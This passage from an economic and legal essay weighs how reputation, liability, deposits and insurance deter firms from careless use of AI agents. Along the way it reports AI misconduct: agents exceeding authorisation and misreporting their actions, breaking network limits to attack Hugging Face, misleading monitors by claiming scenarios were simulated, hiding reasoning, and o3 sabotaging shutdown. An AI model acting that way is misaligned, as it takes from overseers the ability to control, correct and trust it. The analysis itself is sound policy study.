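| Training | Retrains the model | Usually can only choose another model |
| Permissions | Builds limits into its products | Decides which accounts, tools and money the agent gets |
| Monitoring | Can watch the models it hosts | Can compare the agent's reports with what actually happened |
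| Withdrawal | Stops offering the model | Switches off its own agents |

An operator may take the blame for a fault it can't fix. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions a businessman who used AI tools for customer service. When the software quoted wrong prices, he honoured them and kept testing the software to prevent more errors. Apart from changing its supplier, a small operator may not be able to do much more.

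Desai and Riedl rely heavily on permissions. An agent often deals with other software through an application programming interface (API), which accepts only certain kinds of request. If the cup supplier's system refuses any order above 5,000 cups, the café chain's agent can't order 50,000, however badly it was trained. This works on both myopic and far-sighted agents because it doesn't depend on a later penalty. But an API that lets an agent send emails can't easily stop it from lying in them, and the limit on orders is useless if the agent can get into the supplier's system some other way.

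Monitoring has to be quick to stop a short-lived agent. Anthropic built a classifier that sorts an agent's actions into acceptable and suspicious, and blocks attempts to escape from a test before the agent carries them out. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If staff can't rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work, but an agent that runs for an hour could have finished by then.

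OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the bookkeeping company spent $30,000 a year on running its agents, monitoring at that rate would cost $6,000 a year, the same amount as care cost in the earlier example. OpenAI's figure comes from its own training and testing and varies a lot between tasks, so an operator's bill could be different.

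Developers can also require operators to take precautions as a condition of access. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to isolate its tests from the internet by default, state what is off limits, and monitor each run. A small group of testers who badly want early access will probably agree. Supervising thousands of operators such as café chains in this way would be much harder, and Anthropic doesn't apply these practices to customers who use its safeguarded models.

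### When careful firms still get caught

Suppose that even a careful firm has a chance *a* each year that its agents misbehave and others trace the misconduct to it. This is the part of the control gap that outsiders discover. A careless firm's chance is *q*, as before, and either firm loses all its future business if it happens. The careful firm earns R − *c* this year and keeps its name with probability 1 − *a*, so

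V = R − *c* + δ(1 − *a*)V,

which gives

V = (R − *c*) / (1 − δ(1 − *a*)).

A firm that skips care for a year saves *c* but raises its chance of losing V from *a* to *q*. Care therefore pays only if

*c* ≤ (*q* − *a*) × δ × V.

The bookkeeping company earns R = 16 and spends *c* = 6, in thousands of dollars a year, with δ = 0.9 and *q* = 0.10.

| Chance that a careful firm is caught (*a*) | Value of the firm (V) | Most that care can cost and still pay |
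|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9.0 |
| 0.02 | 85 | 6.1 |
| 0.04 | 74 | 4.0 |

Care that costs 6 is barely worthwhile at *a* = 0.02 and no longer worthwhile at 0.04. When *a* is 0.04, care cuts the chance of disgrace by six percentage points instead of ten, which by itself would lower the highest cost at which care is worthwhile from 9 to 5.4. The name is also worth less, since even a careful owner may lose it through bad luck, and this lowers the limit further, to 4.0.

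Care can fail to pay even if it prevents most of the trouble. Suppose, as before, that outsiders trace one case in five to the company. Then *a* = 0.04 means careful agents still cause trouble in one year out of five, and *q* = 0.10 means careless ones cause it in one year out of two. Care prevents 60% of the trouble, but the company won't pay for it. If outsiders traced two cases in five, both chances would double, the limit would rise to about 6.3, and care would barely pay.

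A better model can also make an operator less careful. With *q* = 0.10 and *a* = 0.02, the company just finds care worthwhile. If the developer then halves the trouble its model causes, both with and without the operator's care, *q* falls to 0.05 and *a* to 0.01. The most the company would spend on care falls to about 3.3, so it stops paying for care, and the chance that it is caught in any year rises from 2% to 5%. With one case in five traced, its agents now cause trouble in one year out of four instead of one in ten, although the model is safer. A developer that wants to protect outsiders may therefore have to insist on the operator's precautions even after improving the model.

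The incentive to be careful returns if people can tell that a firm was careful and forgive it. The bookkeeping company would then lose its reputation only if it was careless, and would again be willing to spend up to 9. Similarly, a negligence rule makes a firm pay damages only if it was careless. Under strict liability, a careful firm also pays for any harm, so it gains less from taking a given precaution.

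Firms don't know how far they fall short of controlling their own agents. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not lead it to expect misconduct as severe as that in the four incidents. In a simulation it later built of the Mythos 5 case, the model was willing to take severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. Anthropic's newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved about 30% of the time.

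OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction in AISI's simulations. According to Eastern Eye, GPT-5.5 never completed an unauthorised attack of a certain type, though AISI tested it less, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Both sets of tests left out the usual safeguards, and the models may have suspected that the scenarios weren't real, so these percentages are not estimates of *a*. But they suggest that a firm can't count on *a* falling with each new model.

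### Pauses and a shelved model

Firms can always fall back on pausing work on a model or withholding it, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, along with outside hacking tests of unreleased models. In September, after an agent in training got through a gap in its network restrictions, OpenAI stopped the training run and temporarily halted similar work on its most capable models, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Late that month, it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

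Outsiders can't observe why a company did any of this, but it helps to ask who would have been harmed and when the company acted.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, as we would expect of a firm that fears losing customers. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to exceed its authorisation and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose its actions. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, so its own users would have suffered. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users.

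But customers want agents to finish their work as well as obey. Digital Trends notes that GPT-6.1 Astra got better at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within its limits. Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that it is hard to keep an agent within its permissions while letting it push through obstacles. If the café chain's agent stops to ask the branch manager about every substitution, she may switch to one that doesn't. A developer can also lose customers through a reputation for unfinished work, and users will notice unfinished work sooner than an agent that exceeds its authority.

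The training pauses are harder to explain by lost business. Hugging Face was harmed as an outsider rather than as a customer, and companies in other industries lose little business over harm to outsiders. OpenAI says it slowed down because of the break-in and because of early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the level of hacking ability that its safety rules class as critical. It doesn't mention any order from a court or regulator, but it could certainly expect lawsuits and investigations, and a second break-in would have been very hard to defend in court if it had done nothing after the first.

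A developer also has to protect itself from its agents. OpenAI's agents took control of one of its internal systems shortly before they attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic now lists its own models hacking out of its systems among the risks it must guard against. The threat to its own systems gives a developer a reason to take care even if outsiders never hear of an incident. This reason applies mostly during training and testing, since an agent at work in the café chain is more likely to damage the chain than the developer.

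Anthropic took some of its precautions before the summer's scandals, when no public incident had forced it to. It discarded the three days of training in February and froze its environments in April. That spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Conviction is a plausible motive, but so is business sense, because a model that cheats on its tasks is a worse product and a stolen model is a lost asset. Most of what outsiders know about these measures comes from Anthropic's own account in August, when it had good reason to show how careful it had been.

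Anthropic also says that the world would benefit if all developers had a verifiable way to slow down together. A company might want this because it fears the technology, or because it fears that rivals would catch up during its own pause. The motive matters, since a firm that paused because of public attention may speed up again once people stop watching.

### Training for what outsiders can see

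Hiding misconduct can be cheaper than preventing it. For the bookkeeping company at *a* = 0.02, keeping its name is worth about 76 from next year onwards. Care costs 6 and leaves an expected loss of 1.5, for a total of 7.5, while carelessness has an expected loss of 7.6. If the careless company can spend 2 a year to have its agents write such reassuring reports that clients notice only half as much of the trouble, its expected loss falls to 3.8 and its total cost is 5.8. The reports are then the cheapest option, although the agents falsify as many accounts as before.

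A model may learn to look good to its trainers without anyone planning it, because they can reward only the behaviour that they or their software can see. The disclaimers that Anthropic found in February are a mild example. The company also discovered that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce before acting. It tries hard to avoid this, because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to hide what it is really doing.

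When researchers questioned Mythos 5 about the incident, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Anthropic also found that some of its newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the incident because they were misled by the model's insistence that everything was simulated. Those monitors caught the other incidents, and the company's live blocking monitors caught this behaviour reliably.

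A developer can reduce the danger by keeping some of its checks out of training, so the model is never rewarded for passing them. Anthropic says it modified the classifier it uses in training to avoid encouraging models to evade it. But a buyer who sees a model with a clean record can't easily tell whether the developer made it honest or only good at hiding misconduct. If the buyer pays the same price for both, the developer earns nothing extra for the honest model, which costs more to make.

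### Should the agents themselves be liable?

If careful firms can't prevent all misconduct, the law could try to deter the agents directly, as *How to Count AIs* proposes. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib compare holding only people liable to a legal system that could punish only Walmart when an employee went on a murderous rampage. Walmart may not have been able to foresee the murders, but the employee could have chosen not to commit them. They argue that an AI agent also makes decisions that even a careful user could not foresee or afford to monitor, so the law should give the agent its own reason to refrain from misconduct.

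To deter AI agents through punishment, the law needs what has been called "thick identity", a way of picking out lasting agents, each with its own coherent set of goals. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna is blamed whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But if each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will willingly confess to whatever Betty did, and the law has to punish both to deter them. Copies of Claude might be like either pair of twins, and it is hard to tell which from their behaviour.

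Arbel and colleagues would avoid having to answer this by creating "algorithmic corporations", or A-corps, which people own and AI agents run:

1. A human owner sets up the A-corp, discloses the ownership, and gives a digital certificate to an AI manager.
2. The manager uses the certificate to make contracts and spend the A-corp's money, and can grant other agents limited permissions.
3. If the A-corp does harm, the victim can sue it, and can trace its owner.
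4. Damages leave the A-corp with less money and computing power, which its agents need to pursue their goals.

An AI manager that wants to keep those resources should share control only with agents whose goals match its own. Some managers will choose badly, and their A-corps will waste money and close. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with coherent goals, and therefore to take precautions against being sued.

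This would do little to deter a myopic agent, which gives no weight to the future and so won't protect a future budget. Badly run A-corps might still run out of money, but victims would suffer while that happened, and the survivors would include A-corps that were good at not being caught. The human owner would want to protect the investment, so deterrence would again depend on threatening people.

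The A-corp might also be unable to pay the victim. If it holds $10,000 and destroys $80,000 of the photographer's work, she is $70,000 short unless she can also sue its owner. Arbel and colleagues would hold an owner responsible when the owner could reasonably have prevented the harm. If the owner was careful, the photographer could recover only the A-corp's $10,000.

Far-sighted agents are better candidates, but they might resist shutdown, as DeBardeleben warned. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged attempts to shut it down in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when researchers told them they would never run again.

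Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would leave responsibility entirely with people and companies. They point out that liability often depends on a person's intent because a stricter rule might deter lawful speech. Today's AI programs have no liberty to protect, so the law can judge what they do by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold the people behind them to those standards. Companies that train a model, adapt it or offer it to the public would each owe a duty that depends on their role. Replacing a person with an AI agent also shouldn't lower a company's duty of care. The café chain, for example, would be as responsible for its agent's lie as for a human buyer's.

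Desai and Riedl fear that treating software as a legal person would let companies avoid liability, as Air Canada tried to do. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, add that the law can achieve what supporters of AI personhood want without making the agent a person, by attributing its conduct to the people and firms behind it.

In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that the law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers. All of them have acted through human officeholders, whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An A-corp would have a human owner, but AI agents would hold its offices.

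The two sides disagree partly about how much of an agent's misconduct a careful firm can prevent. If it can prevent most of it, making firms pay for carelessness deals with most misconduct. If it can't, Arbel and colleagues are right that there will still be many victims even when firms are careful. But a firm that can't make its agent behave can still decide not to use it, and Ayres and Balkin explicitly include the choice to use AI among the things the law should regulate.

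Suppose an agent saves the bookkeeping company $5,000 a year but, even with every reasonable precaution, has a 10% chance each year of destroying $80,000 of a stranger's data. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would expect to pay $8,000 a year, so it would switch the agent off. Under a negligence rule, the careful company would owe nothing and keep the agent running.

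## When the firm itself has reason to leave

A company can escape the consequences of its agents' misconduct by closing before anyone discovers the misconduct. Suppose the bookkeeping company's agents falsify accounts in March and its owner shuts it in June. Clients who find the errors in September can no longer take their business elsewhere in response, and suing the company may get them nothing. So in March the owner has little more to lose from the falsified accounts than the café chain's purchasing agent, which operates for only one day, has to lose from its own misconduct.

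### How long a firm must expect to last

In the condition for when care pays, a discount factor of 0.9 covered both interest and the chance that the firm would close. To separate them, let 0.9 stand for interest alone, and let *h* be the chance that the firm leaves the business in any given year for reasons that have nothing to do with how careful it is. Then

δ = 0.9 × (1 − *h*).

As before, the bookkeeping company earns R = 16 and spends *c* = 6, in thousands of dollars a year, and outsiders detect one lapse in ten and trace it to the company.

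| Yearly chance of exit (*h*) | Value of the firm (V) | Most that care can cost and still pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9.0 |
| 0.04 | 74 | 6.4 |
| 0.05 | 69 | 5.9 |
| 0.10 | 53 | 4.3 |
| 0.20 | 36 | 2.6 |

Care that costs 6 is worthwhile at *h* = 0.04 but not at 0.05. The break-even point is about 4.8%, which means an average life of 21 years. Many young companies can't expect to last that long, so an owner who doesn't plan to leave may still be too short-sighted to take care.

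Better detection makes up for a firm's shorter life. If outsiders caught one lapse in five, a firm would still profit from taking care at exit rates up to about 17% a year, or an average life of six years.

### Selling the name on the way out

Kreps's solution was that a departing owner can sell the firm's name. Suppose the bookkeeping company has a 5% chance of exit each year, but an owner who leaves can sell the name for half of what it is worth to someone who stays. He then loses only half as much by leaving, which has the same effect as cutting the exit rate to 2.5%. The most he would spend on care rises from 5.9 to about 7.2, so care is worthwhile again. With a 10% chance of exit, he would have to sell the name for a little over half its full value for care to be worthwhile.

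The prospect of selling the company's name gives the owner a reason to be careful only if he will receive the proceeds himself. If the company is insolvent, they go to its creditors.

The price also depends on whether customers will trust the buyer, who may be quite different from the seller. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, studies a firm whose only asset is its name. If customers can't see when a name changes hands, good names can always be sold, even if all trade will stop on a known date. A known end date destroyed the name's value in Kreps's model, but here the name keeps its value because sellers differ in quality, so customers can still learn something from a good record on the last day.

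Tadelis (2002), in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, adds that when firms' names can be bought and sold, an owner about to retire has exactly as strong an incentive to work hard as a young one.

Keeping the sale of a firm's name secret improves the seller's incentives but harms the customers he leaves behind. Tadelis's 1999 model has no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. If there were one, customers would trust every good name completely, and incompetent or dishonest buyers would then pay for that trust too. The bookkeeping company's owner might take care until his last day, then quietly sell to someone who drops the human checks and moves the work to the cheapest model available. His clients would keep trusting the name because they wouldn't know he had left.

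A law could require firms to announce such sales, but this might remove their reason to take care beforehand. The working paper behind Tadelis's second article, also called *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, concludes that the market for names can collapse if changes of ownership become public. Deb (2012), in *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names*, finds an equilibrium in which the market doesn't collapse. In that equilibrium, customers still trust a respected name after seeing it change hands, and competent firms can set themselves apart by buying such names.

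Both results are theoretical, and we don't yet know which one fits AI companies. But if a bookkeeping firm's clients know it has been sold, they can at least ask the new owner which model he uses and who checks its work.

### Closing, selling up and changing names

So far the owner's exit has had nothing to do with his conduct. But he may also leave because clients have caught his agents falsifying accounts, then open a new company the following week.

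Suppose the new company costs $5,000 to set up, earns nothing for two years while customers get to know it, and then does as well as the old one. With δ = 0.9, waiting two years reduces the value of the business from $100,000 to $81,000. Getting caught therefore costs the owner $24,000 instead of $100,000, and his expected loss from a careless year falls from $9,000 to about $2,200. To make $6,000 of care worthwhile, customers would have to shun every new bookkeeping company for more than nine years.

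Customers can't avoid this problem just by being more careful. Hu and colleagues cite a proof by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick that when anyone can freely take a new name, a market must either make every newcomer "pay dues" by treating him badly at first or let cheats return without penalty. The first option hurts the honest start-up with a good product and no record, and the second hurts the customer.

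An owner can also sell the valuable parts of a company and leave the debts behind. Suppose the bookkeeping company owes the wedding photographer $80,000 for the files its agent deleted. A rival that bought the whole company would have to deal with her claim, so it instead pays the company $20,000 for its software, hires the owner and his staff, and gives the owner a $60,000 signing bonus. The old company is left with only $20,000 and no employees. The bonus pays the owner personally for something that belonged to the company. If the rival had paid all $80,000 to the company, the photographer could have recovered her loss in full.

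A solvent firm can close the troubled part of its business and keep the rest. General Motors did so in December 2024, when it announced that it would stop funding the driverless taxis of its subsidiary Cruise. Cruise had already accepted its fines, so the closure hardly let it escape punishment. But it could no longer be disciplined by a regulator's threat to keep its taxis off the road or by passengers' refusal to ride in them. People who distrusted Cruise might not have connected it with the cars that General Motors sells under other names.

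Dropping the name of a single product is easier still. A developer that withdraws a distrusted model and releases another under a new name keeps its staff, its computers and most of its customers. The new name helps only as far as customers judge the model and not the company behind it. Large business customers sign contracts with the developer and will remember who made the old model, but someone using an app built on the new model may never learn that the same developer made both.

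### Agents that nobody answers for

A firm can also leave while its agents are still working. If the café chain went bankrupt, its purchasing agent might keep ordering cups for as long as its account held money and an automatic payment covered its running costs. The cup supplier would be dealing with an agent whose owner no longer existed.

Hu and colleagues place such agents at the end of a process they call "principal erosion", which has three levels. At the first level, where most of today's services are, an identifiable operator can bear the consequences of what an agent does. At the second, agents hand work to other agents in long chains, and the person at the end of the chain becomes a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. At the third, there is no principal. Hu and colleagues include in this level abandoned agents, agents created by other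 agents, and agents launched by a decentralised autonomous organisation, a group that runs itself through rules and votes recorded on a blockchain.

An abandoned agent normally stops when the money runs out, but one that earns enough to cover its own running costs might never stop. Hu and colleagues point to agents on blockchains that already control their own digital wallets and produce modified copies of themselves. They expect more of the web's agents to move to the second and third levels, but they don't estimate how many are there now.

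The third level may also be less empty than it sounds, because somebody launched the first agent in every chain, and every agent needs a model and a computer to run on. A developer that hosts the agent's model can cut the agent off, and so can a cloud company that rents it machines. Stopping an agent is much harder if it runs on published weights and spreads copies across many computers. Even then, someone could have required a deposit or a means of shutting the agent down at launch.

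Hu and colleagues would rely on what they call "harnesses" instead of punishment. The system through which agents deal with each other would tie each agent's identity to its configuration, monitor whether it behaved as declared, and automatically restrict or shut down any agent that did not. This could work on an agent with no owner and no concern for the future, but it wouldn't stop an agent that stays outside the system. Hu and colleagues also admit they have not settled how to keep agents from learning to evade the monitoring.

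### Cashing in a good name

An owner who can start again under a new name may do better by building a good reputation and then exploiting it than by keeping it. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, introduced earlier, an agent faces this choice in every period. The agent could also be a company, since the model requires only that a good reputation brings in business and that the owner can replace the name.

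In the model, F is the level of an agent's ratings and M is the maturity of the record behind them, both on scales from 0 to 1. Each period, F moves part of the way towards the score that the agent's latest work deserves, and M moves part of the way towards its latest amount of activity. An agent attracts no business if it has perfect ratings but no record, or a long record of terrible work. In the numerical examples, the business an agent attracts is a fraction √(F × M) of the maximum, so an agent with F = 0.81 and M = 0.25 gets 45% of it.

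An honest agent earns a fee on the money customers entrust to it and chooses how much to spend on good work. A dishonest one takes a large share of that money, then pays to restart under a name nobody knows.

In one example from Gatta and colleagues, the fee is 6% of the money entrusted, a cheat can take 70%, and δ is 0.9. If the best possible reputation attracts $100,000 of customers' money each period, then restarting costs $5,000 and a new name attracts only $1,000. If reputations change slowly enough for us to ignore the change, their formula gives the following results.

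| Money entrusted each period | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating and restarting |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $18,000 | $16,540 |
| $100,000 | $60,000 | $65,540 |

With $30,000, an honest agent earns $1,800 each period, which is worth $18,000 in total. An agent that cheats takes $21,000, pays $5,000 to restart, and gets a new name worth $540, which leaves it with $16,540, so honesty is the better choice. Cheating becomes the better choice above about $44,600, so an agent with $100,000 cheats. Customers are therefore safest with an agent of middling reputation, because the one they trust most will rob them.

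A better reputation brings the agent more business, and each extra dollar of business increases both the value of honesty and the value of cheating. Here it adds 60 cents to the value of future fees (6 ÷ 0.1) but 70 cents to what the agent can steal. In general, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting if the share the agent can steal is larger than the fee divided by 1 − δ. A more patient agent, with δ = 0.95, would gain $1.20 in future fees from each extra dollar, so a better reputation would make it more honest.

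The 70% may be the figure that matters most for a firm. A company whose agents can move money out of clients' bank accounts can steal far more than one that only summarises documents, which can steal very little even from customers who trust it more. Clients are also likely to give the first company larger accounts as its reputation grows.

Gatta and colleagues also solved the model by computer, this time letting reputations change. When each period's results had a weight of only 0.1% in the new reputation, the solution agreed with the formula. As they raised the weight in steps to 20%, the line between honesty and cheating moved steadily away from the formula's prediction. Among agents with poor ratings, a better rating no longer always made cheating more tempting.

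Cheating is generally profitable in fewer situations if the cheat has to start again under a new name than if it can keep the old one, contrary to the usual worry about new names. An agent that keeps its name gets a bad rating, but it also keeps the long record that makes customers take its ratings seriously. A marketplace that catches a cheat should therefore remove its whole record instead of just lowering its score.

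But this assumes that a new name is worth very little, and agents may be able to build a record quickly. Hu and colleagues describe "speed washing", in which an agent completes a huge number of small, honest transactions within hours, then uses that record to cheat in a large one. Customers can learn little from ten thousand ten-cent jobs about how an agent will behave with $100,000. They could protect themselves by weighting past jobs by their value.

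Gatta and colleagues have not yet tested the model on data from real markets for agents, so their numbers show how the incentives work rather than how often agents or firms will cheat.

### Deposits, and what they cost honest agents

One way to reduce the temptation is to require each agent, or its owner, to put down a deposit that is lost if the agent cheats. In blockchain systems, this is called "staking and slashing". In the model, the deposit is a fixed share of the money entrusted to the agent, so it grows with the agent's reputation.

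Suppose the agent must deposit 30% of the money it handles, at a cost of 3% of the deposit each period. If it handles $100,000, it can still take $70,000 by cheating, but it now loses its $30,000 deposit. Cheating is worth about $35,500 and honesty $51,000, so the agent stays honest. Gatta and colleagues likewise found, in their computer solution with slow-moving reputations, that a 30% deposit removed every situation in which cheating had been profitable. The deposit also reversed the effect of reputation, so agents with better reputations were less tempted to cheat.

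By their formula, a deposit of about 8% of the money entrusted would be enough in this example, because the agent also wants to keep its future fees. A myopic agent gives those fees no weight, so its deposit would have to be about 61% to make honesty the better choice within a single period.

Even a deposit influences the agent itself only if the agent loses it before its task or session ends, and if training has made the agent care about losing it. Otherwise the deposit works through the owner, who put up the money and will want to choose a better agent.

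Deposits cost honest agents money too. In the example, tying up $30,000 costs the agent $900 each period out of a fee of $6,000. Gatta and colleagues prove that among agents that stay honest, a larger deposit never raises the quality of their work and may lower it. This is because an agent invests in quality to attract more business, and a larger deposit makes that business worth less to it. They therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating. A market organiser could also reduce the cost by paying interest on deposits or accepting assets that the agent has little other use for.

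Increasing deposits can make cheating more attractive relative to honesty if the deposits are expensive enough. Suppose δ is 0.95 and tying up a dollar costs 7.5 cents a period. Each extra dollar of deposit takes a dollar from the cheat but costs an honest agent $1.50 over time (0.075 ÷ 0.05). Gatta and colleagues show that this can happen in the model, although under their assumptions it doesn't make cheating profitable in any new situations when reputations change slowly.

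Hu and colleagues accept that large deposits could make fake identities too expensive to be useful. They object that this replaces reputation with economic regulation, and that an agent can still change its behaviour after its owner has paid. Neither objection matters much if the deposit is meant to give the owner something to lose.

A more serious limitation is that a deposit based on customers' business may be unrelated to the harm an agent can do to strangers. When the bookkeeping company's agent cleared space in a client's online storage, the job might have been worth $50. A 30% deposit would have been $15, but the photographer lost $80,000.

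### The race between developers

The largest developers are unlikely to close and reopen under another name, but competition can make them short-sighted too. Trout observes that many are start-ups that spend far more than they earn. A start-up that grows more slowly than it promised may lose its investors, and then has to shut down or sell to owners who want faster growth. He thinks the danger of falling behind is more vivid to many such companies than the danger of a rare catastrophe.

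In early 2025, investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue and Anthropic at about 30 times. These valuations depend on future sales, so the companies have a lot to lose and may have reason to be especially careful. But a developer that cares a great deal about its future may still take fewer precautions if they slow it down and it believes that only the winners of the race will have those sales.

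Suppose care delays a developer's releases, and the delay adds a chance *x* each year that its rivals drive it out of business. A careful developer survives the year with probability 1 − *x*, and a careless one with probability 1 − *q*. Care therefore pays only if

*c* ≤ (*q* − *x*) × δ × V.

This condition has the same form as the one for a careful firm that still gets caught, so the earlier figures apply. With the bookkeeping company's numbers, the developer will take care only if it costs at most 6.1 when *x* = 0.02, or 4.0 when *x* = 0.04. If *x* is as large as *q*, the developer won't take care even if care is free. Making its name more valuable doesn't help then, because carelessness is the safer way to protect it.

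Trout argues that the race does less damage to precautions that customers will pay for. A developer that stops its model from inventing facts can sell it to banks, so competition encourages that research, but preventing a rare catastrophe brings in few customers. As evidence of neglect, he cites reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband a team working on controlling future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey results fit his account, although they measure what researchers want rather than what companies spend.

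He also asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if the law made their companies hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident, and suspects they would not. This is only an intuition, as he says, but it suggests that making a developer able to pay for its accidents may change little if it mainly fears losing the race.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The condition predicts this behavior, because a developer with a long lead loses very little by pausing, while one without a lead may lose its place.

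Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and Musk posted "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down.

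Amodei's proposal is consistent with Anthropic's February decision. A developer that won't slow down alone may sincerely want everyone to slow down together, because *x* shrinks if its rivals wait too. But one large company that refuses can keep *x* high for the others. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Evaluators need not delay a release, so committing to them alone was much easier than committing to slow down alone.

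Firms sometimes pause despite the race. Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work that summer while their rivals carried on. A pause of a few weeks may add little to *x*, and after the break-in at Hugging Face the chance of getting caught again must have seemed high. Promising to stop until adequate safeguards exist is far riskier, because nobody knows how long that will take.

### Making the loss outlast the firm

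Four remedies try to keep something at stake after a firm has gone.

| Remedy | What remains when the firm has left | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Money that someone else holds | Ties up honest firms' money |
| Insurance that outlasts the firm | An insurer that must still pay victims | Makes the owner careful only if the insurer checks |
| Successor liability | A buyer who takes on the old firm's debts | Needs a buyer |
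| Personal liability of directors | The people who ran the firm | Few people could pay for a large disaster |

A deposit can make up for future business that a firm's owner doesn't expect to see. With a 10% chance of exit each year, the bookkeeping company would spend at most $4,300 on care. A deposit of about $20,000 would make it worthwhile to spend the full $6,000, assuming that tying up the deposit costs 3% a year. If the company were certain to close at the end of the year, it would need about $60,000 at stake. In both cases, whoever holds the money must keep it until clients have had time to discover any misconduct, because a deposit wouldn't deter an owner who could collect it on his last day.

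Insurance protects victims better than it disciplines a departing owner. Some liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If the bookkeeping company closes in June and the photographer claims in September, such a policy pays her nothing. Other policies cover any harm done during the insured period, no matter how late the claim is made, so she would be paid.

But the owner has already paid his premium and won't pay more because of her claim. He has a reason to take care only if the insurer inspects his work beforehand and charges him less for doing it well. Hu and colleagues point out that insurers don't yet have the methods to price the risks of AI agents. Trout prefers a mutual insurer owned by the developers, which might check more thoroughly, since the companies that remain would have to cover the losses of any that left.

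Successor liability makes whoever takes over a business liable for harm the business did before the takeover. In the United States, a company that buys another's assets ordinarily doesn't take on its debts, but courts make exceptions, for example when the buyer merely continues the old business or the sale was meant to escape creditors. If such an exception covered the rival that hired the bookkeeping company's staff, the rival would owe the photographer the missing $60,000. Expecting this, the rival would have offered the owner $60,000 less, so he would have paid for the deletion even though he had left.

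The rule also gives buyers a reason to investigate. Suppose one company in five has an undiscovered liability of $80,000. A buyer who can't tell which companies have it will take $16,000 off every offer. An owner with good records of what his agents did can show that he deserves the full price. The prospect of a sale could therefore encourage a company to monitor its agents, whereas the fear of lawsuits often discourages it. But a buyer who faces unlimited claims may not buy at all, and the owner of a careful company then loses the reward for his good reputation.

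Successor liability does nothing when a firm closes without a successor, but the firm's directors can still be held liable. Ramakrishnan proposed making directors personally liable for catastrophes if their company had not employed credible independent investigators. A director with $2 million can't compensate the victims of a $100 billion disaster, but the risk of losing his house gives him a strong reason to try to prevent one. Personal liability is most useful when the company has nothing left to lose, because it gives the director less reason to gamble on an untested agent.

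Personal liability for directors is a weaker deterrent if the company has bought insurance that pays their damages. It can also punish directors for agents they could not have controlled, which would discourage careful people from becoming directors. It therefore makes most sense for decisions that directors clearly control, such as skipping a test or ignoring a warning.

Rules that depend on finding the owner don't work against one who has launched agents anonymously and disappeared. Insurers are unlikely to cover someone they can't identify, and he may have neither a buyer nor a board of directors. A deposit still works against him because someone else already holds the money, but only in markets that refuse to deal with agents without one.
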